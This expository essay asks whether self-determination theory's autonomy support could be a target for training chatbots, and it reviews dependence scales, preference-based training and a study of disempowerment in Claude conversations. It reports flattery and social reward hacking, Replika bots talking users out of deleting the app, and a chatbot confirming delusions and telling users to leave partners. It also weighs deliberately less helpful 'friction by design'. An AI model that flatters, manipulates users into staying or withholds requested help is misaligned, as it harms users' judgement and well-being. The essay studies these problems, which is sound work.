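# Autonomy support from self-determination theory as a target for chatbot behavior

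## What do self-determination theory and harmful dependence mean?

Self-determination theory is a theory of what motivates people and what they need to do well. It grew out of Edward Deci's experiments in the early 1970s on how rewards affect people's interest in a task. Deci and Richard Ryan have since extended it to schools, workplaces, sport, health care and parenting. Its central claim is that people thrive when their surroundings satisfy three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Much of the research describes how good teachers, parents and doctors treat people, and those descriptions could also serve as a target for training chatbots, programs that use a large language model to hold conversations. The hope is that if a chatbot respects people's own reasons and initiative, fewer of them will become unable to manage without it.

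Autonomy in self-determination theory does not require doing things alone, and dependence is not always bad for the dependent person.

### The three needs

Self-determination theorists use "need" narrowly. Ryan and Deci (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory*, define needs as nutrients that are essential for growth, integrity and well-being. They compare needs to vitamin C, because a person who goes without it long enough gets scurvy whether or not they wanted any. A strong desire for something therefore does not make it a need. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, require a need to be psychological, essential to well-being, part of evolved human nature, distinct from the other needs, and universal. The desire for power does not qualify, because it tends to appear when people are trying to make up for missing autonomy.

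Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and endorsing what one does. When autonomy is frustrated, people feel pushed in a direction they do not want to go, and often feel inner conflict. Competence is the experience of being effective and growing in ability. When competence is frustrated, people feel helpless or like failures. Relatedness is the experience of caring for others and being cared for by them. When relatedness is frustrated, people feel excluded and lonely. Ryan and Deci's 2017 book treats giving to others as equally important to relatedness as receiving care, but it is less obvious how a chatbot could give users the experience of caring for others.

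The list came out of experiments. Positive feedback made people more interested in an activity, which suggested a need for competence. Paying people for something they already enjoyed made them less interested, presumably because they came to see the reward as their reason for doing it, and this suggested a need for autonomy. Researchers needed to include relatedness in the theory when they turned to dull but useful activities, because people take these on more fully when they feel connected to whoever is encouraging them.

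### Why satisfaction and frustration have separate scales

Researchers now measure the satisfaction and frustration of each need separately, rather than as opposite ends of a single scale. Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund (2021), in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale*, explain why with examples from work. An employee who has no choices lacks autonomy satisfaction. An employee whose boss forces them to do a task in a particular way suffers autonomy frustration, which is more active. A need can therefore go unsatisfied without being frustrated, although frustration does imply a lack of satisfaction.

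Their questionnaire therefore has six scales, one for satisfaction and one for frustration of each need. One autonomy satisfaction item asks whether decisions at work reflect what the employee really wants, while the matching frustration item reads "I feel pressured to do many of the things I do at work". The six-scale structure fitted the answers of 1,432 employees in Norway and the United States. Earlier studies had also found that frustration predicts bad outcomes over and above low satisfaction, so a researcher who measures only satisfaction will miss part of the harm. For example, a chatbot that gives a correct but indifferent answer may satisfy no need, while one that nags a user into a plan actively frustrates autonomy, but the satisfaction scores for the two could look much the same.

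Some researchers now add a third state, the feeling that one's needs have been set aside or neglected. Dalgas, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2024) call it need unfulfillment in *Exploring the process of restoring psychological needs*, and Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) list measures of it among the theory's recent developments. Dalgas and colleagues interviewed 42 Danish adults about exercise and sport. People whose needs had been frustrated by outside pressure tended to withdraw from the situation, whereas people whose needs were merely unfulfilled tended to do something about it. The interviews relied on memory, in some cases of school gymnastics decades earlier, but they suggest that neglect and pressure call for different remedies.

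### From controlled to autonomous motivation

The theory also sorts motives by how far they are a person's own. *Self-Determination Theory*, an encyclopedia entry by Ryan and Deci (2022), describes five types. A nurse who practises Spanish for half an hour every evening, for example, could be acting from any of them.

- External regulation: the hospital pays a bonus to staff who pass a language exam. If the bonus goes, so does the practice.
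- Introjected regulation: nobody is offering or threatening anything, but the nurse would feel guilty about skipping an evening, or wants to look good in front of colleagues. The pressure has moved inside.
- Identified regulation: the nurse has concluded that it matters to speak to patients in their own language, and practises for that reason.
- Integrated regulation: that conviction has joined up with the rest of the nurse's life, with an idea of what good nursing is and with a marriage into a Spanish-speaking family.
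- Intrinsic motivation: the nurse enjoys it. Irregular verbs are a good puzzle.

External and introjected motives count as controlled, and the other three as autonomous. Integrated motivation, however wholehearted, is still distinct from intrinsic motivation because the nurse is practising for the sake of something else. Most people have several of these motives at once, and researchers often combine them into a single score for relative autonomy. People whose motivation is more autonomous tend to perform better and have greater well-being.

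Introjection is especially relevant to chatbots because a person can feel compelled to open an app every day even when nobody is making them. A log of their visits would look the same as that of someone who comes back out of interest.

### Autonomy, independence and structure

Because autonomy concerns willingness, it is compatible with depending on other people. Ryan and Deci say in their 2017 book that a person can be dependent or independent, and in either case willingly or unwillingly. The nurse who chooses a teacher and gladly follows the lesson plan is both autonomous and dependent. If the hospital cancels the class and tells staff to learn from a book, the nurse becomes independent but less autonomous. The 2022 entry makes the same point about couples, who can easily be "autonomously dependent" on each other.

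*Conceptualizing Parental Autonomy Support* (Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2007) tested whether parents encouraging adolescents to be independent is distinct from parents encouraging them to act on their own values and interests. The questionnaire answers formed two distinct factors, one for each kind of encouragement. *A Self-Determination Theory Perspective on Parenting* (Joussemet, Landry and Koestner, 2008) reports that only encouragement to act on their own values and interests uniquely predicted how well the adolescents were doing. These findings are about parents and may not apply to chatbots, but they are a reason not to assume that a chatbot supports autonomy whenever it tells users to work things out for themselves.

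Autonomy support means that a helper draws out and respects the other person's own reasons, wishes and initiative. Controlling behavior means that the helper pressures the person toward the helper's agenda. Need support is the wider term for help with any of the three needs. Cheon, Reeve and Vansteenkiste (2020) describe teachers who fear that supporting autonomy will become permissiveness and that providing structure will become control.

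Self-determination theory treats autonomy support and structure as separate dimensions. Jang, Reeve and Deci (2010), in *Engaging Students in Learning Activities*, define structure as the amount and clarity of information about what a teacher expects and how students can achieve it, and chaos as its opposite. Structure supports competence because it is hard to feel effective without knowing what to do. Joussemet and colleagues describe permissiveness as a lack of structure, and say autonomy support concerns how a helper provides structure.

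An experiment with children's painting, published by Koestner, Ryan, Bernieri and Holt in 1984, shows the difference. The experimenters gave two groups of children the same rules and gave a third group no rules. One group heard the rules as bare demands, while the other also heard reasons for them and an acknowledgement of how the children might feel about them. The bare demands lowered engagement, but the children who heard the explained rules stayed as engaged as those who had no rules.

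Jang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real lessons, sending trained observers into 133 American high school classrooms. Teachers who gave more autonomy support also tended to give more structure, which suggests that the two are compatible. Both predicted how engaged students looked to the observers, but only autonomy support independently predicted how engaged the students said they were. By this account, a chatbot can give firm, detailed, step-by-step guidance and still support autonomy. However, Jang and colleagues class repeating instructions that a person already understands as controlling.

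### Harmful dependence on a chatbot

Harmful dependence is reliance on a chatbot that the user cannot easily reduce and that damages abilities, relationships or well-being. A translator who runs every document through a chatbot, but checks the results and could easily go back to dictionaries, is not harmfully dependent despite the heavy use. A student who uses a chatbot only twice a week does fit the definition if they have tried and failed to start an essay without it and their writing is getting worse each term.

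In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 empirical studies and found the terms "dependence", "overreliance", "addiction" and "compulsive use" used interchangeably. They sorted the studies into three strands: compulsive use, cognitive overreliance (handing over one's thinking) and emotional dependence (attachment to the system). They also point out that reliance is not inherently problematic, though some of the studies call it dependency.

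Time spent chatting does not reliably show which kind of reliance a person has. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a central role in managing distress. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 agreed that they felt dependent. Those 74 typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others typically used one several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the two groups.

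Surprisingly, the self-described dependent users mostly disagreed with the items on existing dependence scales. Even "I rely too much on AI chatbots" got a median answer of 2 on a four-point scale. Milton and colleagues conclude that scales modelled on addiction miss what dependence on a chatbot is like. But by calling themselves dependent, many of these young people may have meant only that they use chatbots all the time, in which case the low scores were accurate and there was little harm to record. The written answers partly support Milton and colleagues' conclusion. A programmer described coding skills beginning to atrophy, and others doubted that they had the skills they had thought they had. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so the survey provides little evidence about emotional dependence.

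Milton and colleagues interpret the answers through the three needs. In their view, users lose autonomy when they delegate, competence when their skills fade, and relatedness when they ask a chatbot instead of a friend. But delegation doesn't always reduce autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense. Someone who happily lets a chatbot pick a restaurant has lost no autonomy, though someone who feels unable to make a decision before consulting it, as one participant did, may well have.

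There are at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use, by the count in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. Along with a scale of emotional dependence that Milton and colleagues drew on, these are the main ones:

- The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items on preoccupation, loss of control and impaired functioning. Its developers modelled it on the psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder.
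- The Affective Dependence Scale, in the wording Milton and colleagues used, asks whether people always need chatbots to be available, whether they could bear to lose access, and whether they think they are emotionally dependent.
- The Conversational AI Dependence Scale, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, built for Chinese college students, has 20 items on uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, use of the chatbot to change one's mood, and negative impacts.
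- The 22-item AI Dependence Scale covers emotional, functional and cognitive dependence and loss of control. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives sample items: feeling insecure without AI, delegating almost all academic tasks to it, asking it for answers before thinking, and having tried to cut down without lasting success.
- The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items on excessive trust, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without a chatbot. It has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, and *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats its scores as a degree of reliance, with no implication of addiction.

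The first and third scales come closest to measuring harmful dependence as defined here, because both include questions about loss of control and about harm. A contented user who has come to no harm could score fairly high on the eight-item scale. Dagnino and colleagues found measures that mix dependence with harmless use even more. One study added up answers about finding it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, regarding it as an intimate friend, and preferring it for finding information, though that preference may show only that the tool is useful. A change in a total score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which items changed. All of these scales also rely on users to notice what is happening to them, and the slow loss of a skill is the hardest change to notice.

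### How training shapes what a chatbot does

A language model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing, and developers then train it on judgements about its replies. In the standard method, human raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a single score. If replies A and B receive scores a and b, the probability that a rater prefers A is usually modeled as 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), and training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The chatbot picks up the habits that the scores favor, including habits that no rater meant to encourage.

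Instead of relying on human choices for the signal, developers can write criteria, for example that a reply should ask for the user's own view before recommending anything, and have an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) mark replies against them. They can also use preference optimization, which doesn't need a reward model. They collect pairs of replies, mark the better one in each pair, and train the chatbot directly to make that reply more probable relative to the other, usually with a limit on how much the chatbot may differ from the original model. The marks can come from users, hired raters, psychologists or an LLM judge. To train for autonomy support, developers would have to put it into one of these signals, as an instruction to raters, a written criterion, or a rule for deciding which reply in a pair is better.

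## Why train for psychological needs rather than user approval?

User approval is the easiest signal to train a chatbot on because developers can collect huge numbers of ratings almost as soon as replies appear. But a reply that people like when they first read it may not benefit them over the following months. Psychological needs are meant to describe what benefits people in the longer term, and psychologists already know something about which kinds of help meet those needs.

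### Social reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A standard example is a cleaning robot that learns to knock over vases because it gets points for cleaning up mess. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to conversation. They define social reward hacking as an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn the system short-term rewards while harming the user's long-term psychological well-being. The rewards could be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings.

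Flattery is the clearest example of the problem. If someone shows a chatbot a business plan with an obvious flaw, praise is more likely than criticism to get a thumbs-up, so training on ratings makes praise more common. Kirk and colleagues also describe emotional tactics that keep people from leaving. Chatbots on the companion app Replika have tried to talk users out of deleting the app, and users of such apps have reported heartbreak after policy changes and distress during routine maintenance. These reactions show how strong users' attachments can be, but not that training for ratings or longer chats caused the attachments.

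Most alignment research takes the user's goals as given and evaluates whether the system serves them. Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with a chatbot changes both those goals and the user's judgement of whether the chatbot is meeting them. They use the term socioaffective alignment for alignment that accounts for how the user and the chatbot influence each other. If they are right, approval is a poor measure of progress, because ratings would go up whether the chatbot became more helpful or its users became easier to please.

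### Three dilemmas and three needs

Kirk and colleagues then turn to the three needs as an alternative aim for chatbots. They pair each need with a conflict that can arise within a single person.

Competence is at stake when a user's present and future interests conflict. For example, a student may want an essay finished tonight but also want to be able to write one in June. A chatbot that writes the essay satisfies the first wish but gives the student at best a shallow feeling of competence. Kirk and colleagues suggest "friction by design", small barriers that nudge people away from AI help so that their abilities do not decline. A chatbot could also use evidence and sound argument to help people change their habits, if they want such help.

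Autonomy concerns the boundary between self and system. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a chatbot that has become a confidant could strongly influence a user's decisions. Kirk and colleagues describe autonomy as making choices that are authentically one's own "rather than brought about through the agency of another". This is slightly stricter than Deci and Ryan's concept, under which a person can act autonomously while willingly following someone else's suggestion.

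Kirk and colleagues concede that autonomy is hard to operationalize. The main difficulty is telling legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. For example, a lawyer who talks to a chatbot every night for three months may decide to become a teacher. The chatbot may have helped the lawyer recognize a long-standing wish, or it may have praised every mention of teaching until the lawyer came to want it. The lawyer could sincerely endorse the decision in either case.

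The need for relatedness raises the question of how to balance AI companionship with human relationships. A companion chatbot can relieve loneliness and may partly meet this need. It can also make human relationships harder if someone gets used to a partner that never disagrees and loses practice at compromise. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI, which makes a vicious circle possible. For the same reason, a correlation between heavy use and loneliness does not show which caused the other.

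### What users approve of in practice

Kirk and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than measurements. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, and two of its four authors were at Anthropic.

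They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
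- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot. In severe cases they do so systematically, and may say that they trust only its ethical guidance.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. In severe cases this happens across many parts of life.

A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability.

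Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

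Users mostly asked for the responses they got, and they rarely pushed back. In one group of conversations, the chatbot wrote ready-to-send romantic messages and gave instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending them, and users returned for the next message. In another, it labeled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.

The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users sent a message that the chatbot had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Disempowerment potential was more common among users who relied heavily on the chatbot. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources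 of support had collapsed.

These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. Errors also matter more when what is being counted is rare. If the method wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

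To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift toward personal topics cannot fully explain this, since the share also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual. The people leaving ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations will make up more of the rated ones.

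The study's ratings bear most directly on approval as a target. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three forms. Approval fell well below average when there were signs of actual value judgment or action distortion, but stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify those conversations, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying. A developer could ask for ratings a month later, once people had seen the results of the advice, but someone who still held the false belief would probably still give a thumbs-up.

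Users' apparent preference for these replies does not mean that today's training rewards them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model (their term for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude, and used the preference model to choose among them. Increasing the number of replies to choose from did not substantially change the share of disempowering choices. So selecting replies with this preference model neither reinforced users' apparent preference nor counteracted it. The model that graded the replies was noisy, and sometimes graded identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

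Data of this kind cannot show that the chatbot caused the harm. Someone who asks Claude for a breakup message might otherwise have asked a friend to write it, and regretted that too. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, since each rating covers a whole conversation and comes only from users who chose to give one. The researchers saw conversations one at a time, so they could not observe anyone becoming dependent over weeks, and the count misses users who were harmed but never mentioned it. Other companies' chatbots may differ. Randomized trials and studies that follow the same people over time could address most of these problems.

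### What developers already write about reliance and autonomy

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both partly overlap with the three needs.

The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic tries to train into Claude. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable roughly when the person would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is very close to autonomy in self-determination theory. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. That distinction protects competence without assuming that everyone wants to get better at everything. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while also helping them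 find support elsewhere, which protects relatedness.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses "autonomy" in a different sense. It includes the aim to "maximize users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool", where autonomy mostly means freedom to have the chatbot do what one wants. OpenAI came closer to autonomy support earlier, when it introduced the February 2025 version and wrote that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

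In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language or behavior that could add to isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees the chatbot as a companion. It has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor app developers can override it. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from within OpenAI, describes the goal as a warm default personality that does not seek emotional bonds with the user. These guidelines are meant to protect people's relationships with each other and do not require the chatbot to meet the need for relatedness itself.

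Neither company's models follow these norms perfectly. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models had compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover every kind of rule, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle reliance in particular. OpenAI has, however, added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

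### Other possible targets

The simplest alternative to approval is for the chatbot to follow users' stated preferences, including about how it treats them. Someone who wants blunt criticism can ask for it, and developers don't need a theory of human nature. Developers can also ask the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, surveyed more than 1,000 people on how models should behave. But the chatbot can change users' stated preferences, which is the problem Kirk and colleagues raise. People also tend not to give instructions about harms they don't expect, and few begin by asking a chatbot not to let them become dependent on it.

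Life satisfaction, a person's rating of their life as a whole, reflects more than the moment. However, it depends on health, money, work and family, so a developer would struggle to trace a change in it to particular replies. Kirk and colleagues also distinguish well-being as pleasure from well-being as meaning, and a single satisfaction score could fail to separate the two. Psychological needs are easier to connect to a conversation, because a rater can judge whether a reply pressures the user or ignores their reasons.

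The closest alternative to psychological needs is empowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it, which they recommend building into preference models. Their definition includes acting on one's own values, which is much the same as autonomy, and they agree with Deci and Ryan that willing deference can be harmless. They are less concerned about lost skills. In their example, a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS is no less empowered. In self-determination theory, the loss could matter for competence if it left the navigator feeling less capable. Sharma and colleagues' definition has no direct counterpart to relatedness.

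However, their definition includes accurate beliefs, which the three needs leave out. Some users in the study came to believe, with the chatbot's encouragement, that they were prophets. Such a user may well feel willing, capable and deeply understood, and so could score highly on all three needs. A developer who trained only for need satisfaction might therefore reward the same flattery that training for approval already rewards, so the target would also have to include honesty.

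### Is it paternalistic?

Developers who train a chatbot to serve people's needs rather than their requests are deciding what is good for people who never asked them to. When a user asks for a message turning down a wedding invitation, for example, such a chatbot might first ask what the friendship means to them. Sharma and colleagues admit that the high ratings in their data may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and it is not obvious that a company should train its product to resist that desire. Friction by design is especially open to this objection because it deliberately makes the chatbot less helpful.

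OpenAI makes a version of this objection in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write the plan without first insisting that the user justify the business ethically.

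The best reply to the objection is that autonomy support rules out most of the feared behavior. A chatbot that lectures the tobacco entrepreneur, or withholds an answer to teach the user something they don't want to learn, is pushing its own agenda, which is controlling behavior by definition. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. Training for approval isn't neutral either, because the developer has chosen to favor what users want while reading the reply over what they will want next year.

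This reply works well for autonomy but less well for the other two needs. A chatbot that promotes competence or relatedness could become overbearing, for example by setting exercises for people who want answers or telling someone who is happy alone to join a club. The objection therefore gives developers a reason to let autonomy limit the other two needs, so that the chatbot offers to teach or encourages company only when the user has some wish for it. OpenAI's rule on emotional reliance doesn't follow this approach, because an adult who wants a chatbot as their main confidant can't opt out of the rule. Sharma and colleagues also make an exception for acute crises, where they think immediate safety should come before empowerment.

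Some people still want to be told what to do. In the preference model test, giving a direct answer to someone who had asked for a value judgment to be made for them was counted as disempowering, but asking for their consent was not. A chatbot could therefore ask once whether the user wants a verdict or help thinking it through, and then do as they say. This seems reasonable for a new user, but less so for someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year, because the chatbot may have influenced what they consent to.

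## What do the questionnaires measure, and can they be used on a chatbot?

The obvious way to find out whether a chatbot supports people's psychological needs is to ask its users, and psychologists have written plenty of questionnaires that developers could use. In *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment*, Kermavnar, Avsec and colleagues (2024) counted 31 original scales and 89 studies that had modified them, and found little consistency in how researchers defined the needs or tested the scales. The questionnaires most relevant to chatbots ask either how a person is doing, how a helper treats that person, or what a technology does to its users.

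### How the person is doing

The usual questionnaire is the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS). *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) tested it in four countries. People with higher satisfaction scores reported greater well-being, and people with higher frustration scores reported more ill-being. These associations held regardless of how strongly people wanted their needs satisfied, which fits the theory's comparison of needs to vitamins.

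The scale has 24 statements, with four measuring the satisfaction of each need and four measuring its frustration. In Olafsen and colleagues' workplace version, employees rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). "I feel confident that I can do things well at work" counts toward competence satisfaction, and "I seriously doubt whether I can do things well at work" counts toward competence frustration. The questionnaire doesn't measure what caused these feelings.

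Olafsen and colleagues compared their six-factor structure with a three-factor one, which treats satisfaction and frustration as opposite ends of each need. The six-factor structure fitted better in all four samples. Among the American employees, it scored 0.95 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, and the three-factor structure scored 0.66. Satisfaction and frustration of the same need correlated at about −0.6, so people high in one were usually, but not always, low in the other.

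However, some of the six factors overlap a lot. Competence frustration and relatedness frustration correlated at 0.84 among the Americans, compared with about 0.5 among the Norwegians. American employees who feel like failures may also feel excluded, or the Americans may have answered all the unpleasant statements in the same way.

That possibility is a problem for the whole scale, because the satisfaction statements are worded positively and the frustration statements negatively. If people respond differently to negative wording, two factors will appear even where there is only one need. *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scales probably do not validly measure need frustration* (Murphy, Watts and colleagues) bases that conclusion on eight samples. Payne and Schimmack (2025) agreed that the scale measures three needs, each running from frustrated to satisfied, and warned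 against interpreting differences between satisfaction and frustration scores.

A shorter rival, the 18-item Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, provides some evidence on the other side. Alexe, Abalasei and colleagues (2022), in *Psychometric Assessment of the Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale*, gave it to 642 professional athletes in Romania. They tried models with three needs that allowed for similarities among the satisfaction items, the frustration items or both, but only the six-factor model, which separates satisfaction from frustration for each need, fitted well. So the distinction between satisfaction and frustration may be real even if the most popular scale measures it badly.

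### How the helper behaves

On the climate questionnaires, people rate someone who has power over them or is supposed to help them. Students rate an instructor on the Learning Climate Questionnaire, patients rate a doctor on the Health Care Climate Questionnaire, and employees rate a manager on the Work Climate Questionnaire. The items are nearly the same in all three. The long form has 15 items and the short form has six, and people answer on a seven-point scale. The short form covers whether the helper offers choices, understands the person, shows confidence in them, encourages questions, listens to how they would like to do things, and tries to see their side before suggesting a new approach. A chatbot could do all of this in one conversation, so these questionnaires are the easiest to adapt.

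Olafsen and colleagues used the six-item work version. Its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer all the items alike) was 0.94 in every sample. Employees who rated their managers highly tended to report higher autonomy satisfaction, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.71. Correlations with competence satisfaction were weaker, from 0.21 to 0.44. Each employee answered both questionnaires at the same time, so a good mood could have raised both scores.

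The six items describe rather different behaviors, so if employees give them all similar marks, as an alpha of 0.94 suggests, they are probably rating how much they like the manager overall. A developer whose chatbot scored low would not know what to fix. The items also don't cover controlling behavior, so a chatbot that offers choices and then nags might still score well. "I feel understood by my manager" is a particularly risky item to reward, because flattery is a good way to make people feel understood.

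### What the technology does

A chatbot can be pleasant to use and still make a person's life worse. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, proposed a model for separating these effects, called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience). It divides a technology's effects on needs into six "spheres of experience". For someone who uses a chatbot to manage a household budget, these would be:

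- Adoption: why the person started. They may have wanted to get their spending under control, or their spouse may have insisted.
- Interface: what the controls are like to use, for example how easy it is to correct a wrong figure.
- Task: one job done with the chatbot, such as sorting last month's spending into categories.
- Behavior: the wider activity that the task is part of, in this case managing money.
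- Life: everything else, including whether the person feels more capable in general and how much time they now spend with other people.
- Society: effects on people who don't use the chatbot, such as budgeting advisers who lose their clients.

Needs can be met in one sphere and frustrated in another. Peters and colleagues give the example of a casual game so satisfying that it crowds out friends and more important activities. This harm appears only in the life sphere, so they think a company has to measure there before it can claim its product is harmless. However, they don't expect every product, such as a superbly designed egg timer, to have a measurable effect on a person's life.

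The conflict can also run the other way. *A Psychological Need-Fulfillment Perspective for Designing Social Robots that Support Well-Being* (Janssen and Schadenberg, 2024) describes a robot that helps people reach their life goals by imposing strict rules on how they do each task. It also gives an example of needs conflicting within one sphere. A classroom robot that raises its voice and waves its arms when students stop paying attention may help them learn, but it also pressures them.

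Peters and colleagues wrote a questionnaire for adoption and three called the Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction (TENS) scales, for interface, task and life. They described these as first versions, which mixed positive items with reverse-scored negative ones. In *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres*, Burnell, Peters and colleagues (2023) revised the TENS scales to score satisfaction and frustration separately, and added a scale for behavior. People answer each item from 1 to 7. The final version has three items per subscale, so the task, behavior and life scales have 18 items each. The interface scale has 12 because it leaves out relatedness, on the grounds that buttons and menus cannot connect anyone to other people.

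The autonomy items show how much the sphere matters. The interface scale includes "I can customize [Facebook] to suit my needs". The life scale includes "[Facebook] gives me more freedom to do what really interests me" for satisfaction and "[Facebook] makes it harder to find time to pursue what matters to me" for frustration, and the same person could easily agree with all three items.

Burnell and colleagues tested the scales on 1,221 users of Facebook, TikTok and the online learning platforms Blackboard and Moodle. Internal consistency was above 0.75 for every subscale, and the expected factor structure fit the data reasonably well, though least well for the interface scale. Competence satisfaction at the interface correlated at 0.76 with a standard usability questionnaire. This correlation is a good sign that the subscale works, but it also means much of what the subscale measures is ordinary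 usability.

People whose needs are satisfied in one sphere usually have them satisfied in the others. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* (Jeno, Diseth and Grytnes, 2021) notes that in Peters and colleagues' preliminary data, need satisfaction at the interface predicted satisfaction in the task, which in turn predicted satisfaction in life. But 9% of the TikTok users in Burnell and colleagues' study scored above the midpoint for both autonomy satisfaction at the interface and autonomy frustration in life, as did 5% of Facebook users and 5% of Blackboard users. Few students are addicted to Blackboard, so some of these scores probably reflect resentment of coursework or careless answers rather than addiction.

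Burnell and colleagues also asked for star ratings, which correlated about twice as strongly with autonomy frustration at the interface (−0.38) as with autonomy frustration in life (−0.19). A developer who trains on ratings will therefore learn much more about interface problems, such as awkward menus, than about problems in users' lives, such as evenings lost to the product. Rewarding a chatbot for its interface or task scores would have a similar problem. A chatbot that produces a finished budget in ten seconds should score very well on both, even if its user no longer knows where the money goes.

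The spheres are also harder to separate for a chatbot than for Facebook. The conversation is the interface, and for someone who uses a companion chatbot, it is also the task and the behavior. Burnell and colleagues' reason for leaving relatedness out of the interface scale does not hold for a chatbot that asks users about their day.

### Two users with the same net score

Subtracting frustration from satisfaction can give two people the same net score even when a chatbot affects their lives differently. Suppose one person averages 6 for satisfaction and 3 for frustration on the autonomy items, and another averages 4 and 1. Both have a net score of 3, but the first gets a lot of freedom from the chatbot and some interference with things that matter to them, while the second gets a modest benefit and no interference.

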